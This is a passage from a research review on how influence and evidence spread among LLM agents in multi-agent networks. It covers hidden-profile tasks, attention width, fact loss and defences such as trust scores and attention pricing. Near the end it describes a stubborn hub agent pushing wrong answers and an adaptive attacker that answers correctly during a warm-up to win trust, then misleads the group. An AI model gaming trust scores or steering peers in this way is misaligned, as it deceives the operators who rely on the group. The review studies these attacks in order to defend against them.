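No label was better than another and the agents exchanged no arguments, so the larger models' influence can't have come from evidence. This makes findings from other settings that "strong models lead the group" ambiguous. On exam questions, for example, a stronger model is usually right more often, and its influence could come from better arguments, this firmness, or both.

If a small model held the decisive evidence, the most influential agents would not have the best evidence. For example, an agent on a cheap model might receive the website's database log while an agent on an expensive model reads the complaints. Minegishi and colleagues didn't test a case like this, since their game had no right answer. They cite work by El and colleagues, in which the agents with the correct answer had the most influence, and by Pappu and colleagues, in which mixed teams outperformed their strongest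 member when correct reasoning was easy to recognise. When it was hard to recognise, plausible errors crowded it out. The agents in Minegishi and colleagues' game also exchanged only single labels, so a small model could not have shown the others its log.

### Telling agents to trust one another

Designers can also change how readily agents follow one another by describing their relationships. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a short passage to each agent's instructions that scored every pair of agents from −1 to 1. They changed nothing else, including which agents could read one another. Depending on the experiment, the score described how favourably the two agents regarded each other, how much they trusted each other's statements, or how they responded to each other's proposals. In the last case, a high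 score meant that the agents should follow each other's lead.

The clearest results come from a team of three different open models that answered 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Each model answered alone, then read the others' answers and revised its own twice. The table covers questions on which the models disagreed at first.

| Outcome | All pairs told to resist each other's proposals | All pairs told to follow each other's proposals |
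|---|---|---|
| **All three agree at the end** | 33.8% | 76.9% |
| **They agree on the right answer** | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| **They agree on a wrong answer** | 11.2% | 32.0% |

Agreement on the right answer doubled, but agreement on a wrong answer nearly tripled, so the share of agreements that were correct fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. Agents rarely abandoned a correct two-to-one majority for a unanimous wrong answer in either condition (2.8% and 1.9% of such cases), so most of the extra wrong agreements must have started from a wrong majority or from three different answers. In those cases, the agents agreed on an answer because they were willing to agree, when they would otherwise have remained divided.

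Describing all the relationships between agents as positive, rather than giving no description, lowered the accuracy of the final majority vote in 10 of 12 comparisons across two teams, two sets of questions and three kinds of relationship. Describing them all as neutral lowered it in all 12. Even a bland statement about colleagues can therefore affect a group's answers. This is relevant to products such as OpenAI's multi-agent feature, whose standing instructions describe all the agents as equally capable, although Shen and colleagues didn't test that wording.

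All the relationships in these experiments were mutual, and every agent knew about all of them. The results show how much agents agreed, but not whether one gained influence at the others' expense. A group in which everyone trusts one agent and that agent trusts nobody would be closer to the website example, but it remains untested.

### What an agent could read and what it takes in

So far, the agents have received every message in full. Liu and colleagues model agents with limited attention, among whom influence can concentrate even in a fully connected group. In their model, reader i first gives each source j a score, s_ij. The score is the share of i's messages that come from j, multiplied by j's social power, which is a version of influence centrality. The reader then divides its attention as follows:

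c_ij = s_ij^(1/β) / (s_i1^(1/β) + s_i2^(1/β) + ...)

Here c_ij is the weight that source j actually has in i's update, and β is the *attention width*. A small β exaggerates the differences between scores and a large one evens them out. Suppose a reader has three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Attention width | Source with score 0.5 | Source with score 0.3 | Source with score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
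| **0.1** | 99.4% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| **0.5** | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| **1** | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| **10** | 35% | 33% | 32% |

At a width of 1, with equal social power for everyone, the formula returns the ordinary weight matrix.

Liu and colleagues prove what happens at each extreme. When attention is narrowest, each agent follows only its top-scoring source. Suppose one agent, the favourite, is the top source for every other agent, and the favourite's own top source is a second agent. Every other agent then copies the favourite, and the favourite copies the second agent. These two agents each have half the influence, and the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted opinions that would be as accurate, is 2.

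With slightly wider attention, let ρ be the most that any reader gives to sources other than its top one. The agents outside the leading pair can then have at most ρ of the influence between them, so the pair has at least 1 − ρ. The squares of two shares with a given total are smallest when the shares are equal, so they add up to at least (1 − ρ)²/2. This gives

N_eff ≤ 2 / (1 − ρ)²

If readers give at least half their attention to their top source, ρ is at most 1/2 and the effective sample size is at most 8, however large the group is.

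The more agents each reader can read, the narrower its attention must be, because many weak sources can together draw attention away from the strongest. Suppose every reader's top source scores twice as high as its next one. In an all-to-all group of ten, the theorem guarantees the limit of 8 for widths up to 0.25. In a group of a thousand, it does so only for widths below about 0.09.

At the other extreme, very wide attention makes each reader weight everyone it reads equally. If reading always goes both ways, an agent's influence is then proportional to d, the number of agents it reads, and the effective sample size approaches

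(d_1 + d_2 + ...)² / (d_1² + d_2² + ...)

In a group of ten where every agent reads every other, every d is the same and the effective sample size is 10, the best possible when all have equally good evidence. In a star of ten, the hub reads the nine outer agents and each outer agent reads only the hub. The d values add up to 9 + 9 = 18 and their squares to 81 + 9 = 90, so the effective sample size is 18²/90 = 3.6. The hub has half the influence. Wider attention doesn't help the outer agents because they have only one source. The effective sample size stays below 4 however many outer agents are added.

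Like effective sample size itself, neither theorem takes account of who has the better evidence.

### From the formula to language models

The theorems about width describe simplified agents that average numbers according to the formula, discuss for a very long time and have almost no anchoring. Liu and colleagues use another theorem to relate these agents to language models. If no answer differs from the formula's prediction by more than δ, and no agent's openness exceeds λ, the models' opinions stay within δ/(1 − λ) of the simplified agents' opinions. With errors of at most 2 points and openness of at most 0.8, the gap can't exceed 10 points. For agents without anchoring, λ is 1 and the theorem gives no bound.

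The gap stayed within this limit in all 254 runs the researchers checked. But they fitted the openness to each run afterwards, and in 30% of the runs the limit was at least 250, far larger than the errors the groups made. The simplified model's fit is more informative. It explained 74% of the variation in the groups' estimates, while a plain average of the first estimates explained 28%.

The tests also apply attention width outside the language models, which are not given β. A program calculates each reader's weights, adds the highest-ranked messages to the reader's prompt until they cover 90% of its attention, and withholds the rest. At a width of 0.1, the reader in the table above would receive only one of its three messages. The experiments therefore show what happens when agents read fewer peers, but not whether a model that received all the messages would ignore most of them.

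In one controlled test, twelve agents running on Qwen2.5-3B estimated a number from noisy private signals, while a leader at the centre kept giving a wrong value. The group's error was about 42 with narrow attention (a width of 0.1) and about 5 with a width of 10. When the researchers removed social power from the scores, the error was about 5 even with narrow attention. The leader's influence over the group therefore came from the program's rule of favouring prominent sources.

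Other tests used existing benchmarks. In HiddenBench, each agent holds a different clue, and the group can find the right option only by combining them. In Werewolf, the agents must identify a liar from one another's alibis. Debate uses hard multiple-choice questions that each agent can try to answer alone. The researchers placed an agent that promoted a wrong answer at the hub and compared the results with those from groups whose hub agent did not.

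| Test | Wrong hub, narrow | Wrong hub, wide | No wrong hub, narrow | No wrong hub, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HiddenBench, 8 agents** | 8% | 73% | 58% | 72% |
| **HiddenBench with Llama-3.1-8B** | 2% | 27% | 55% | 33% |
| **Werewolf, 6 agents** | 0% | 87% | 71% | 91% |
| **Werewolf, 16 agents** | 0% | 59% | 16% | 59% |
| **Debate, 8 agents** | 30% | 37% | 35% | 31% |

With eight agents in HiddenBench, the wrong hub caused most of the loss in accuracy, since groups with narrow attention and no wrong hub still got 58% right. In Werewolf with 16 agents, narrow attention was enough to cause harm. Accuracy was only 16% even when the hub made no false accusation, because the agents never received most of the alibis. Liu and colleagues' method for evening out attention among sources restored much of the lost accuracy in HiddenBench but less in large games of Werewolf.

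Wider attention doesn't always help. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with it when there was no wrong hub, falling from 55% to 33%, perhaps because it handles long prompts poorly. In Debate, attention width made little difference. Each agent had its own answer and the network had no single bottleneck, so the wrong agent's messages made up only a small share of what the others read. Of these tests, Debate is the closest to an ordinary discussion among well-connected agents, and the effect was weakest there.

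Putting a capable agent in a prominent position can also be useful. In another test, 16 agents had to choose colours that differed from those of their neighbours in a network. Two agents ran on a model with 7 billion parameters and the rest on one with 1.5 billion. The groups ended with about 9 clashes when the stronger agents had the most neighbours and about 15 when they had the fewest. On programming tasks that agents could complete separately, the advantage of a central position reversed from one run to the next.

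## Does good evidence held by little-read agents reach the group's answer?

Good evidence held by only one or a few agents often fails to reach the group's answer, mainly because its holders don't mention it or because later messages leave it out. On one set of tasks, GPT-4.1 groups went from 4% to 93% accuracy when every agent had to state all its facts at the start. Language models usually use evidence once they have read it, even when a stubborn hub agent contradicts it. But the experiments so far haven't varied an agent's position separately from the quality of its evidence, so they can't show how much less often good evidence reaches the answer when few agents read its holder's messages.

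### A design that would separate position from evidence

Suppose five agents in a star network investigate an outage. Four have documents unrelated to the cause, and the fifth has a log entry that points to the database. The fifth agent is the hub in half the runs and an outer agent in the rest. For each position, the log entry is strong evidence in half the runs and weak evidence in the other half. A strong entry appears in 90% of database failures and 10% of network failures, while a weak entry appears in 55% of database failures and 45% of network failures.

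The agent with the entry always reports these figures in the same sentence and with the same stated confidence, and all five agents run on the same model. Only the agent's position and the two numbers change. If the group starts at even odds, the strong entry justifies 90% confidence in the database and the weak one 55%, so the group should move by 40 percentage points for the strong entry and 5 for the weak one. The table shows how far the group would move if a single factor determined its answer. The figures for position are illustrative.

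| What determines the answer | Hub, strong entry | Hub, weak entry | Outer agent, strong entry | Outer agent, weak entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position** | +40 | +40 | +5 | +5 |
| **Evidence** | +40 | +5 | +40 | +5 |
| **Model prior** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mixed result is also possible. If the strong entry moves the group's answer by 40 points from the hub but only 5 from the edge, the group can use good evidence but doesn't get it from agents that few others read.

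In a harder version, the hub holds a weak entry favoring the network and an outer agent holds a strong entry favoring the database. They then swap entries, as in the earlier test for override. Together, the two entries justify 88% confidence in the database, regardless of which agent holds which.

Researchers would also need to record whether the outer agent states its figures, whether the hub passes them on, and whether the other agents give them the right weight. They should measure the agents' probabilities as well as their messages, because *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* found that many changes of belief don't show in what agents write.

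### Hidden profiles

Most of the relevant experiments use *hidden-profile* tasks, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985 to study how groups of people pool information. Every member receives a set of shared facts that favour a wrong option. Each member may also receive facts that nobody else has, and the group can identify the right option only by combining them.

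In one such task, four agents choose whether to evacuate to a town reached by a tunnel, a city reached by a bridge, or a hill with a poorly equipped school. The facts they all share favour the town or the city. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they do. The other two agents hold a similar pair of facts about the tunnel, so the group should choose the hill.

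The task comes from HiddenBench, the set of 65 hidden-profile tasks that Liu and colleagues used to test attention width. Li, Naito and Shirado built HiddenBench and tested 15 models on it, mostly in groups of four (*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, 2025). Babu, Kaur and colleagues ran 12 other models on the same tasks, with agents speaking in a fixed order, and also wrote a set of travel-planning tasks (*Consilience*, 2026).

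| Who took part | Split facts, before discussion | Split facts, after discussion | All facts in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People, three tasks** | 13% | 39% | 60% |
| **GPT-4.1, the same three tasks** | 1% | 23% | 73% |
| **15 models, 65 tasks** | 8–22% | 30% | 81% |
| **Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of the 15** | 22% | 67% | 98% |
| **12 models, 65 tasks** | 9% | 27% | 70% |
| **DeepSeek-v4-Pro, one of the 12** | 8% | 43% | 95% |
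| **12 models, travel planning** | 25% | 50% | 37% |

Part of the gap in HiddenBench comes from how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. They generated 57 of the 65 tasks automatically and kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when the facts were split among agents. This explains the low scores before discussion, but not why discussion closed so little of the gap.

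On the three tasks that both people and GPT-4.1 attempted, discussion closed 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1, so people have the same problem to a lesser degree. Babu and colleagues cite a 2012 review of 25 years of hidden-profile experiments, which found that groups of people discussed shared facts far more than unshared ones and chose correctly less often than groups with all the facts.

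A model that can solve a task alone can't always solve it as a group. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 groups scored 75 points lower than single GPT-5 agents with all the facts. The travel-planning tasks were an exception, with groups whose members each held some of the facts doing better than single agents that had them all. A single agent may overlook details in a long prompt that become clearer when several agents introduce them in turn.

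These tasks test whether the group uses evidence that only one agent holds, but not whether it matters how many others read that agent. All the agents can read one another, and no single agent has decisive evidence.

### Do agents mention what only they know?

To find out where the evidence gets lost, Li and colleagues changed how agents shared their facts in 18 of the tasks. In one version, each agent's first message automatically included all its facts. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Both models could combine the facts once they had them, so much of the problem was that agents left out their own facts.

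The size of these gains is uncertain because the starting figures look unusually low. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55% on the full benchmark, and the researchers drew 15 of the 18 tasks at random. The scores after full disclosure are more informative because they are close to what single agents achieve with all the facts.

In another version, an extra agent summarised in every round what the others had disclosed. This raised accuracy to 71% for Gemini-2.5-Flash but only to 24% for GPT-4.1. The summary added no new facts, so the Gemini groups must also have often stated the facts they needed without combining them.

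Asking agents to share information was less effective than making them share it. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 37% when the prompt warned that agents might have different information and 47% when it told them to share everything, compared with 23% with neither instruction. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either. Accuracy rose from 11% after five rounds to 23% after 15, then fell to 13% after 20.

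Larger groups did worse. Groups of three reached 51% after discussion, while groups of seven reached 2%. However, the larger groups had different tasks, and the researchers used only five to seven tasks for most group sizes.

People don't readily volunteer private facts either. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups choosing between candidates disclosed an average of 1.7 private facts about the best one. When a language model facilitated the discussion, they disclosed 2.3.

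### Facts lost during discussion

Evidence can also disappear after an agent has mentioned it. *The Deliberative Illusion* split each news story or moral dilemma into up to about 15 facts and marked those that could change someone's judgment. Four agents each received some of the facts and an assigned answer to a yes-or-no question. Each agent wrote an opening post that included all its facts, then revised it over three rounds. GPT-5 checked which facts remained.

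The table shows the share of important facts that still appeared in at least one agent's post in all-to-all discussions. The opening posts contained nearly all of them.

| Model | Moral dilemmas, round 1 | Moral dilemmas, round 3 | News, round 1 | News, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 79% | 47% | 66% | 32% |
| **Gemini 3** | 93% | 77% | 85% | 65% |
| **Qwen 3.5** | 95% | 78% | 92% | 72% |

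The choice of model mattered more than who read whom. In a two-way chain, GPT-4.1 groups kept 27% of the important facts from news stories, while the other two models stayed within about two points of their all-to-all results.

Reading other agents' posts made the loss worse. When GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their own posts three times without reading anyone else's, they lost 19% of the important facts in the news stories, compared with 68% in discussion. The agents tended to keep general statements and drop details. In the website example, a group would be more likely to remember that the database had problems than that it stopped four minutes before the first network error.

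The design probably exaggerates how much an agent with a document would forget. Agents had instructions to keep their facts as far as possible, but in later rounds they saw only their own previous post and the posts of the agents they read. An agent that left out a fact could recover it only from another agent's post, whereas Agent C in the website example still has the log in its context and can cite it again. Each agent also had to fit its view into one paragraph, and a fact missing from that paragraph may still have affected its answer.

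In a separate test, the researchers chose moral dilemmas with a generally accepted answer that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After discussion, the group judged 19.2% of these cases wrongly. The paper attributes these errors to lost facts, but it doesn't compare them with discussions in which no facts were lost. Some errors could also come from ordinary variation between runs, since the researchers selected cases that the model had answered correctly once.

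In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, subject and network, the group's majority answer also matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. For a yes-or-no question, this is a moderate tendency towards the model's prior. The groups' facts may have favoured the same answer, so the match doesn't show that the groups ignored them.

### Evidence against a hub

Liu and colleagues ran the closest test of evidence against position. Their HiddenBench groups of 24 had a hub agent that held the wrong answer and read none of the other agents. These groups scored 9% with narrow attention and 73% with wide attention, almost the same as the groups of eight. The hub was equally stubborn at both attention settings, so its control depended on the other agents' clues being absent from the readers' prompts.

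In one task, for example, a team must choose between Maple Lodge, Pine Retreat and Cedar Station after a chemical spill. The shared facts favour Maple Lodge. In one run, an agent with no private clue read only the hub, which warned about Pine Retreat and chose Maple Lodge. The agent chose Maple Lodge too. In another run, it also read that the road to Maple Lodge had washed out and that Cedar Station had a working radio, and it correctly chose Cedar Station.

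In that second run, the agent read three agents that had each chosen a different place, so it had no majority to follow. Its prompt gave the hub's message a weight of 0.42 and the others 0.29 each. The agent still chose the option that the facts supported.

These groups did much better than most of the groups Li and colleagues tested, probably because the prompt told agents to begin by stating facts that others might not have. It also told them to pool everyone's facts. The experiment therefore shows what happens when agents disclose their evidence, which they often fail to do without such instructions.

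### Evidence against a majority, authority or confidence

A lone agent with a correct answer can win over a majority. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three agents a card puzzle in which players choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. The agents ran on four open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers compared the results with 500 discussions among people.

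| Correct agents at the start | Groups of models in which all ended correct |
|---|---|
| **One of three** | 52% |
| **Two of three** | 51% |
| **All three** | 65% |

Adding a second correct agent made no difference. Even groups that started in full agreement on the right answer often abandoned it, so majority pressure can't explain every case in which a lone correct agent failed to persuade the group. Among 96 groups of people that started with one correct member, about 32% ended with everyone correct.

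Tak and colleagues also found that models followed majorities more often than people did, and that a correct minority usually succeeded only if it restated its answer early. But every agent in that study had the same puzzle and could check an argument for itself, whereas a log that only C can open is harder for the others to verify.

The researchers also assigned some agents to be teachers and others to be students. These roles made discussions more rigid, but some teachers still abandoned the right answers they had started with.

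An assertive tone can affect when a group agrees without improving its answer. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents classified passages from maths tutoring sessions, and a third agent settled persistent disagreements. Mixing assertive, empathetic and neutral agents delayed agreement for four of six models, but no mixture reliably improved accuracy. Both agents read the same passage, so the experiment couldn't show whether an assertive agent would prevail over one with better evidence.

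Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, varied evidence quality most precisely. Six copies of grok-4.3 answered questions about fictional situations. Each copy had a private source that gave the right answer, with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%. The researchers then introduced a false report with a stated reliability of 80%.

In all 420 decisions, the agents followed the source with the higher rating. Agents whose private sources were rated 74% or 78% accepted the false report, those at 80% said they were unsure, and those above 80% kept the right answer. With more links between agents, more of them read the report, but the share of readers who accepted it stayed at a third, whether each agent read two, four or five others.

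In this experiment, stated reliability completely determined the answer. Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of following instructions, because the prompt displayed the reliability figures and a rule for using them. Agents in a real discussion would usually have to judge a source's reliability from its message. The networks also had no hub.

Agents may judge badly when they can't check a claim. In another test from *The Deliberative Illusion*, one agent with no special position in an all-to-all group received a false claim about a news story as its evidence. GPT-4.1 recognised all these claims as false when it had the complete story. When the other agents each knew only part of the story, the false claim still appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs. False evidence can therefore spread in the same way as true evidence if no agent that reads it has the facts to refute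 it.

### When agreement is weak evidence

A reader that can't check a claim may instead count how many agents support it. This works only if they reached their answers independently. Bayes' rule gives the odds on a claim after several independent reports:

log-odds after the reports = log-odds before + ln(r_1) + ln(r_2) + ...

Here r_1 is how many times more likely the first report is if the claim is true than if it is false, r_2 is the same ratio for the second report, and so on. We can add the terms only if, once we know whether the claim is true, one report gives us no further information about the others. Reports from agents that read the same source don't meet this condition, because a mistake in the source affects them all.

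Suppose A, B and C all blame the network, and a reader starts at even odds on whether it is at fault. Each would be right 70% of the time if working from independent evidence, and so would the lead's summary. The table shows how much their agreement should change the reader's estimate.

| How A, B and C reached their answers | Odds that the network failed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Each used independent evidence** | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
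| **Each had a 50% chance of copying the lead** | 5.2 to 1 | 84% |
| **All copied the lead** | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |

With a 50% chance of copying, three matching answers provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. If all three copied, they provide only as much as one, and more copies would add nothing. Niu and colleagues calculate that a majority of 17 independent opinions, each right 65% of the time, is right about 90% of the time. If all 17 agents repeat one such opinion, the majority is right only 65% of the time.

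An agent that counts copies of one report as independent evidence can be led to the wrong answer. In the network where each of Niu and colleagues' six agents reads four others, one agent doesn't read the original false report but may read two neighbours that have accepted it. Suppose this agent's own source is 90% reliable, which gives odds of 9 to 1 for the truth. If the agent treats its neighbours' answers as two independent reports, each 80% reliable, they give combined odds of 16 to 1 against the truth, so it would abandon the right answer. But both answers come from a single report, which gives odds of only 4 to 1 against, so the agent should still be about 69% confident in the truth.

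Copies of one model aren't fully independent even if they read different documents, because they share a prior. A shared bias can also make others' opinions seem more convincing than they should. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), participants whose groups started with a shared bias made larger errors and gave more weight to their peers' answers.

### Combinations that remain untested

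None of these experiments fills all four cells of the crossed design. The table shows what the main ones varied.

| Study | Position of the agent with evidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Li and colleagues; Babu and colleagues** | The same for all agents | Split between agents or all in one place |
| **Liu and colleagues** | Spread among agents around a stubborn hub | Clues against a wrong answer with no support |
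| **Abedini and colleagues** | Hub, edge or all-to-all | A wrong answer with no support |
| **Niu and colleagues** | Networks without a hub | Stated reliability from 74% to 90% |
| **Tak and colleagues** | The same for all agents | The same puzzle for everyone |

Abedini and colleagues came closest to testing poor evidence in both positions, and found that a stubborn agent with a wrong answer did much more damage from the hub than from an outer position. Liu and colleagues tested good evidence outside the hub. The missing test is one in which only the hub has the good evidence and an outer agent promotes the wrong answer. Without it, we can't tell how many of these groups' errors came from where the evidence was and how many would have happened anyway.

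The experiments also don't include a star in which an outer agent has strong evidence and the hub summarises it for the other agents. The results with full disclosure suggest that the outer agent's position would matter little if the hub passed the evidence on word for word. If the hub summarised it, the decisive detail would reach the others only if both the outer agent's message and the hub's summary included it.

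These studies also did not systematically test strong evidence that contradicts a strong model prior. In the outage example, such a test would run the design twice, once with a log entry that supports the cause the model already favours and once with an equally strong entry against it. If the group accepts only the entry that agrees with its prior, its success in the first run would look like good use of evidence even though the evidence had made no difference.

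## How can a system be built so that influence follows evidence?

The most direct way to make influence follow evidence is to pass the original evidence along with each conclusion and check claims against it. In one experiment, groups were 35 to 51 percentage points less accurate when agents received a peer's restatement of a fact instead of the original sentence. Anchoring, larger groups and equal attention can weaken a dominant agent, but they do so even when it is right. Trust scores can separate good agents from bad ones, but they require questions with known answers, and an agent can earn a high score and then misuse it.

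### Anchoring and independent first answers

If an agent answers before reading anyone else's answer and then keeps some weight on its own, its evidence continues to affect its opinion throughout the discussion. Abedini and colleagues suggest strengthening this anchoring with strict instructions or by tying the agent to a verified database. They also suggest telling agents to examine a peer's claim step by step before accepting it. Both measures lower peer pull, the share of an agent's settled opinion that comes from others.

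With the weights used earlier, an agent puts 20% on its first opinion, 60% on its current one and 20% on the hub, which gives a stubborn hub 20/40, or half, of the influence on that agent. If anchoring, the weight on the first opinion, rises to 40% and the other two weights shrink in proportion, to 45% and 15%, the hub's share falls to 15/55, or 27%.

Instructions can probably produce this kind of anchoring. Liu and colleagues told some agents to keep significant weight on their own reading of the facts, and the median fitted openness was 0.25 in those runs, compared with 0.61 across all runs. It is less clear that anchoring protected agents from a wrong leader. In a test with such a leader, the group's error stayed at about 42 whether the followers' openness was set to 0.3 or 0.7. The Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts a large difference in error between those settings, so the setting may not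 have changed how the language models behaved.

Anchored agents also hold on to their mistakes. Ruan and colleagues measured two models' accuracy before and after agents exchanged answers:

| Questions | Llama 3.1-8B, before | Llama 3.1-8B, after | DeepSeek-R1, before | DeepSeek-R1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **School maths (GSM8K)** | 88% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| **Exam questions (MMLU)** | 43% | 79% | 62% | 63% |
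| **Competition maths (AIME)** | 3% | 54% | 70% | 72% |

With strong anchoring, Llama would have missed most of these gains. DeepSeek-R1 changed only one of its 100 answers on the exam questions and finished 16 points behind Llama, which had started as the weaker model.

Anchoring can also entrench an incompetent agent. Suppose ten agents read one another with equal weights, and agent i has anchoring a_i. Each agent settles at a_i times its first opinion plus (1 − a_i) times the group's average, m. Averaging over all ten agents and solving for m gives

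m = (a_1 x_1(0) + a_2 x_2(0) + ...) / (a_1 + a_2 + ...)

An agent's influence is therefore its share of the group's total anchoring. If nine agents have anchoring of 0.2 and one has 0.8, the more anchored agent has 31% of the influence. If that agent's error variance is 4 and everyone else's is 1, the group's error variance is 0.43, compared with 0.13 when all ten are equally anchored.

The same formula suggests making anchoring proportional to evidence quality. With anchoring of 0.05 instead of 0.8, the poor agent would have 2.7% of the influence, exactly its best share. A designer rarely knows the error variances, but could still tell agent C to hold firmly to its database log and the lead, which has only skimmed complaints, to give way easily.

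### More agents

Adding ordinary agents dilutes a stubborn agent's influence only if the agents that read it also read the new ones, and in a star the outer agents don't. According to Abedini and colleagues, a stubborn hub gets more than half of the influence once peer pull exceeds 0.33 in a group of four, 0.43 in a group of eight and 0.5 in an infinitely large group. Adding agents therefore raises the threshold slightly, but if members are so easily swayed that peer pull exceeds 0.5, the hub keeps more than half of the influence however many agents are added.

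Narrow attention has a similar effect, even if agents could read everyone. In the version of Werewolf that Liu and colleagues used, the liar sat at the hub, and groups with narrow attention never identified the liar at any of the five group sizes tested, from six to 16 agents.

New agents may also help an error spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models adoption as a matter of exposure instead of averaging. If each neighbour that repeats an error has an independent chance p of passing it on, an agent with k such neighbours adopts it with probability

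1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 20%, an agent has a 20% chance of adopting the lead's mistake if one neighbour has copied it, and a 49% chance if three have. Adding an agent that has already copied the lead is therefore harmful, because it gives the others one more chance to adopt the lead's mistake. New agents best dilute a source's influence when they bring their own evidence and answer before reading the source.

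Larger groups also take more turns. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents and groups with the same total reasoning budget. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and the fitted curve predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with about seven for one. Beyond three or four agents, each had little of the budget left for its own reasoning.

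### Trust scores from questions with known answers

Abedini and colleagues propose, as their main defence, giving less weight to unreliable agents. An operator who knows the right answers to some questions marks the first answer each agent gives, before it has read any other agent's. A program then shows a trust score, such as 0.65, beside the agent's name in its messages. Agents that read these messages are prompted to add up the scores behind each option and follow the most trusted agents instead of the majority.

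The researchers tried three versions with groups of agents that included one defending wrong answers:

- In the warm-up version, agents answer ten extra questions at the start. An agent's score is the square of the share it gets right, so eight out of ten earns 0.64. The scores then stay fixed.
- In the random-update version, everyone starts at 0.5, and the operator adjusts the scores after a randomly chosen fifth of the real questions.
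- The combined version starts with a warm-up and continues with random updates.

They also tested an adaptive attacker that exploits the timing of the warm-up by answering correctly until it ends and then defending wrong answers. The table shows how often ordinary agents switched from right to wrong answers, averaged over the attacker's three positions (hub, edge and all-to-all).

| Model | No defence | Random updates | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Combined, adaptive attacker |
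|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ministral-3-14B** | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| **MiniMax-M2.5** | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Against an attacker that was always wrong, the warm-up at least halved the rate for every model. Random updates helped four models but made MiniMax-M2.5 worse. The warm-up backfired against the adaptive attacker, because the group was now prompted to follow an agent with an excellent record. GPT-OSS-120B, which had resisted best without any defence, gave way most often. The combined version undid much of this harm, but three of the five models still did worse against the adaptive attacker than they had against the simpler one with no defence.

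The scores seem to have worked at the hub too, since GPT-5 mini's average of 0.02 over three positions means the rate there was at most about 0.07. This is unexpected because lowering the weight on a hub should not help agents that have nobody else to read, and the formula for a stubborn hub's influence contains no such weight. A low score may have led outer agents to keep their own answers, which would make the score a form of anchoring.

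Ten questions give only a rough score. An agent that is right 80% of the time will get six or fewer right about one time in eight, which lowers its score from 0.64 to 0.36 or less. The test questions also need to resemble the real ones. Becker and colleagues found that people's errors on one kind of question barely predicted their errors on another, and nobody has shown that AI agents are more consistent.

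A more basic limitation is that the score measures an agent's record, not the evidence it has about the current question. C might have an ordinary record and still be the only agent with the database log.

An agent's stated confidence applies to the current question, but it is a poor substitute for known answers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the models' confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. *DarkForest* (2026) therefore uses confidence as just one input. Its agents answer independently, and the system estimates each agent's reliability from a separate set of questions, which again requires known answers.

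### Evening out attention

The method that Liu and colleagues propose needs no right answers. A program gives each agent a price, which starts at 1. It divides every reader's weight on an agent by that agent's price and rescales each reader's weights to add up to 1. After each round, it multiplies the agent's price by the total weight the agent received:

new price of j = old price of j × (c_1j + c_2j + ...)

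where c_ij is the weight that reader i gave to agent j. An agent that receives more than 1 in total becomes more expensive, and one that receives less becomes cheaper. The table follows one update with three agents, using invented weights.

| Reader | From 1, before | From 2, before | From 3, before | From 1, after | From 2, after | From 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
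| **2** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| **3** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| **Total received** | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Agent 1 received 2.0 in total, so its price doubles, while the prices of the other two halve. For reader 2, the weights become 0.6/2 = 0.3, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. These add up to 1.1, and dividing each by 1.1 gives the values in the table. In the DeGroot model, the update lowers agent 1's influence from 75% to 35%. Once every total reaches 1, all agents have equal influence.

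A source that reads nobody fares worse because it puts all its weight on itself, which already uses up its equal share. Its price therefore keeps rising relative to the others' until its readers give it no weight. In the website example, repeated pricing would end the lead's influence on its readers, even if the lead had the database log.

The next table gives the accuracy of groups with a wrong agent at the hub, with and without pricing. The program updated prices once per round in the large Werewolf groups and several times per round in the other tests.

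| Test | Narrow attention | Narrow, with pricing | Wide attention | Wide, with pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HiddenBench, 8 agents** | 8% | 67% | 73% | 60% |
| **HiddenBench with Llama-3.1-8B** | 2% | 38% | 27% | 39% |
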